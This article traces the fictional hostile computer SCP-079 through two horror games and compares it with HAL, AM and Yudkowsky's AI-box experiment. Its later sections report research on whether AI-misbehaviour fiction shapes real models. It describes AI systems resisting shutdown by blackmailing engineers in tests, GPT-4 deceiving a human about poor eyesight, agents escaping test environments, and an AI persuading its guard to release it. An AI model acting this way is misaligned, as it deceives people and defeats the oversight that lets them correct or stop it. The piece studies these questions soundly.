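The Finnish developer Joonas Rikkonen released *SCP – Containment Breach*, a free horror game, on 15 April 2012. The player is D-9341, one of the Foundation's disposable test subjects. During an experiment on SCP-173, a killer statue, the site's doors and lights fail. The statue gets loose, and the player has to escape past it and several other monsters that have broken out. Rikkonen named the difficulty levels Safe, Euclid and Keter after the Foundation's object classes.

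SCP-079 causes the failure. A screen in its room shows its conversation with Dr. Maynard, a staff member who secretly works for the Chaos Insurgency, a rival paramilitary group. Another agent has let a monster out, and while everyone is busy with it, Maynard gives SCP-079 direct access to most of the site's functions.

According to the fan guide on Fandom, the machine opens and closes doors, sometimes while a monster is chasing the player. It also shows the camera feed from another harmful object on screens around the site. If the player tries to pick up a document about SCP-682, the murderous reptile, it releases gas from the ceiling and announces, "You're not getting out."

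The player can fight back by turning off the remote door control in the electrical room. This leaves SCP-079 nearly powerless, but it also keeps Gate B, one of the exits, locked. When the player next approaches its cell, SCP-079 says, "Human, listen carefully. You need my help. And I need your help." It offers to open Gate B if the player turns the remote door control back on. Then it fills its screen with the X from the original entry and refuses to say more.

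SCP-079 keeps its promise, but both endings at Gate B kill the player. In one the Foundation sets off its nuclear warheads, and in the other its soldiers arrive. SCP-682, which in the entry SCP-079 keeps asking to see, is rampaging outside. SCP-079 calls Gate B the only feasible way out, although the player can also leave through Gate A and be taken by either the Foundation or the Insurgency. SCP-079's speech doesn't show whether it knows any of this.

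In the entry, SCP-079 wants to leave and has nothing to offer in return. In the game, it has stopped asking to leave and wants to keep control of the site. It also explains in full sentences what each side needs, instead of answering in a word or two. This makes it more dangerous and harder to pity. The doctor in the entry could safely refuse its requests because he could go home afterwards, but the player is also a prisoner, so the offer is tempting.

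Rikkonen probably made the change for practical reasons. A player has little reason to run from a computer that can only type, and the plot needed someone to open the cells.

### SCP: Secret Laboratory

Players can control SCP-079 in *SCP: Secret Laboratory*, a free multiplayer game that Northwood Studios released on 29 December 2017. Some players are prisoners, scientists, guards or soldiers, and others are monsters who try to kill them all. Northwood took many of the models and other materials in the game's first version from *Containment Breach*.

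BWIKI's *SCP-079 Gameplay Guide* (2021) explains the role under the June 2021 rules. The player sees through security cameras and switches between them. Operating doors, lifts and electrified gates uses energy, which slowly refills. Helping to kill people earns experience, which unlocks stronger abilities.

SCP-079 has no body, so it works best with a teammate who has one. The guide recommends waiting with SCP-173 near a checkpoint until soldiers walk in, then locking the room and turning off the lights. In the dark nobody can see the statue, so it can move. A player working alone can lock doors to steer people into an electrified gate or towards armed enemies.

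The human players stop SCP-079 by switching on five generators. It dies a minute after all five are running. SCP-079 gets a warning when someone starts a generator, but only other players can turn the generator off. Each running generator makes SCP-079's energy refill faster, so the guide suggests leaving one or two on.

Northwood later weakened the role in version 13.5. The studio explained in its notes, which SteamDB preserves, that locking doors could be "too oppressive" early in a round and cause unavoidable deaths. Players now had to reach the third level before they could lock a door. A blackout had used 25 points of energy and lasted 15 seconds. It now used 40 points and lasted 10 seconds, so each second of darkness took 2.4 times as much energy.

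These rules change SCP-079 more than the 2012 plot did. It can talk to allies at any time, so it is no longer lonely. It is limited by energy instead of memory. Escape doesn't matter, because its team wins by killing everyone else. Little of the original character remains except the old computer and a hostility to humans that depends on who is playing.

Both games are free, so the many later versions of *Containment Breach* are a better sign of interest in it than sales figures. Other developers have remade it in a newer game engine and for virtual reality, and a group of fans released an updated edition on the game store Steam in February 2026. Film companies are now interested in the wiki too. A24's *V/H/S: SCP* is due in 2027 (Anderson, 2026, *Internet Horror Sensation SCP FOUNDATION Movie Coming 2027*), and Neon is making an anthology film (Loving, 2026, *Neon to Produce SCP Foundation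 Horror Anthology Movie*).

### A wire, a bargain and an argument

Hostile computers were familiar in fiction long before 2008. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 controls a spaceship from the start, and nobody has tried to box it. When two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one and politely refuses to open the doors for the other. In *Containment Breach*, SCP-079 also controls the doors, but it uses them to bargain.

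SCP-079 as described in the entry is closer to AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. It hates humans because they gave it a mind but no way to move about or use it. SCP-079 is also hateful and stuck, but it has no one in its power. A critic at the games site Destructoid has compared *Containment Breach* with the computer game based on Ellison's story. There is no evidence that either HAL or AM inspired SCP-079.

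In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, tested whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it. Some people had told him a very intelligent AI would be safe as long as its makers refused to let it out of its box. In his AI-box experiment, he played the AI, and a volunteer who expected to resist played the guard. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the guard could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer the volunteer real money, but the AI could promise anything within the game, such as a cure for a disease.

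Both guards in 2002 let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The players kept their conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments worked. Three wins in five games are also weak evidence of how often a trained guard would give in, especially since a volunteer has less to lose than a real guard. But Yudkowsky was answering people who thought a guard could simply keep saying no, and he showed that some people who expect to keep refusing eventually give in.

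No source connects his experiment with the entry or either game. They still make a useful comparison, because each needs a different precaution.

| Machine | What it controls | Way out, or way to power | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (1967) | The survivors' whole world | Already in power | Nothing the survivors have |
| HAL 9000 (1968) | A spaceship | Already in power | An astronaut disconnects it |
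| Yudkowsky's AI (2002) | A text conversation | Persuading the guard | A guard who keeps refusing |
| SCP-079 in the entry (2008) | A television screen | A telephone wire | Cutting the wire |
| SCP-079 in *Containment Breach* (2012) | Most of the site | A traitor, then a bargain | A switch |
| SCP-079 in *Secret Laboratory* (2017) | Cameras, doors and lights | Already connected | Five generators |

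The Foundation's air gap would have prevented the 1988 escape attempt, but it doesn't stop Maynard, a staff member who can connect the machine himself. The Foundation could require two people to approve any connection, but the player could still bargain with SCP-079 and connect it, because nobody is left to enforce the rule after the breach. The AI in Yudkowsky's game can get out without a traitor or an emergency if it persuades its guard to release it. It could also make the guard promises, so the line between an argument and a bargain isn't sharp.

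### What scary stories teach

Real AI agents got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so it matters whether fiction gives people a sensible idea of containment.

SCP-079 makes the idea of a boxed AI easy to picture. Someone who has never heard of an air gap can see why nobody may plug the machine into a phone line. The later upgrade shows how keepers can weaken their own precautions out of curiosity, and *Containment Breach* adds that isolation depends on everyone with access. Players may remember this particularly well because they are the ones who turn the doors back on.

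One objection to such stories is that they teach people to expect the wrong thing. Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Her first example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television and in *The New York Times*. In his version, the language model GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off a website, so it hired a human and pretended to have poor eyesight. Gefter compared this with the transcripts of the test and called it "wildly misleading".

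SCP-079 goes further than the stories on Gefter's list, because it hates its keepers. An AI could resist shutdown without any feelings about people, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. SCP-079's hatred misleadingly suggests that a dangerous AI will be angry, and that a polite one is probably safe. HAL is a better warning in this respect, as is the SCP-079 of the 2012 game, which does the player the most harm when it offers to help.

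Gefter is right that a misleading anecdote is poor evidence, but later tests give more reason to worry about manipulation by AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think that Anthropic's model, Claude, treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. It had most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. If so, scary stories about AI may influence how AI systems behave, even if the stories are partly about us.

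### SCP fiction inside real AI systems

Anyone who wants to train a model on SCP text can find it easily. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, hosts a collection of the wiki's fiction with pieces of up to 216,000 characters. Another collection there pairs entries with one-sentence descriptions, a format suited to teaching a model to write an entry from a short request. Neither collection proves that any large AI company trained on SCP fiction, but companies that gather text from the open web could easily have picked up the wiki itself.

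Software that reads such text can mistake it for fact, as Google's AI did in June 2026. *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*, by Harrison Dupré for the technology site Futurism, reported at least 20 cases in which the AI summaries above Google's search results presented SCP entries as real. One summary described SCP-565, a dead man's head that walks the seabed like a crab, and cited DNA and dental records. Another began "Hello, I am SCP-426", referring to a fictional toaster that makes people talk about it in the first person.

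The wiki's official style makes its fiction seem real to human readers, and it evidently had the same effect on Google's software. However, the mistake may not have come from training. These summaries draw on web pages that the search finds, so the software may have summarized an entry accurately but failed to mention that it was fiction.

The problem also seems to have shrunk quickly. Digital Trends repeated some of the searches and found that Google had begun to identify the source as horror fiction, according to PCWPlus' *A Google AI szekciója kitalált szörnyeket mutat be valóságos lényekként*, a Hungarian report of 21 June. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) adds that one of the summaries did not reappear in a later check. Harrison Dupré's examples don't include SCP-079.

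*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on whether stories about bad AI make real AI behave worse. The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most of the text about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of specially written documents. AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

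The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning it went against what the AI's developers would want. In a typical question, the model had to choose whether an AI designing its successor should secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

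| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. Bad examples raised the rate by six points on the article questions and did not raise it on the textbook questions. There were only two answers to choose from, so 51 percent is also about what a model would score by guessing.

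Chatbots go through further training before release, so Tice and colleagues also taught all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on good examples. The model trained on text about bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. Bad examples had a more lasting effect when the researchers added them near the end of the first stage of training.

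These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from fiction. The filter removed pages that named fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also pages that named AI companies or used technical terms such as "large language models". The fall from 45 to 31 percent could therefore come as much from removing news and research as from removing horror stories. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added fiction about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion. The fiction helped much less than their plain documents, perhaps because so much of a story is plot and scenery.

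Anthropic had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues cut a version of Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about the company's written principles for the model and stories about AIs that behave well. They wrote the stories with those principles in mind, and Claude is a much more capable model, which may explain the better result. The improvement doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, since good examples could help whatever the cause. Futurism's *Blame Game* is openly sceptical of the company's explanation, which it describes as blaming the internet at large.

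None of this isolates the effect of SCP-079. Nobody has trained one model with the entry and another without it, and the difference would almost certainly be too small to measure. The first stage of Tice and colleagues' experiment used about five billion tokens of documents about bad AIs. The entry is perhaps 1,300 tokens long, so it would take nearly four million copies to match that amount.
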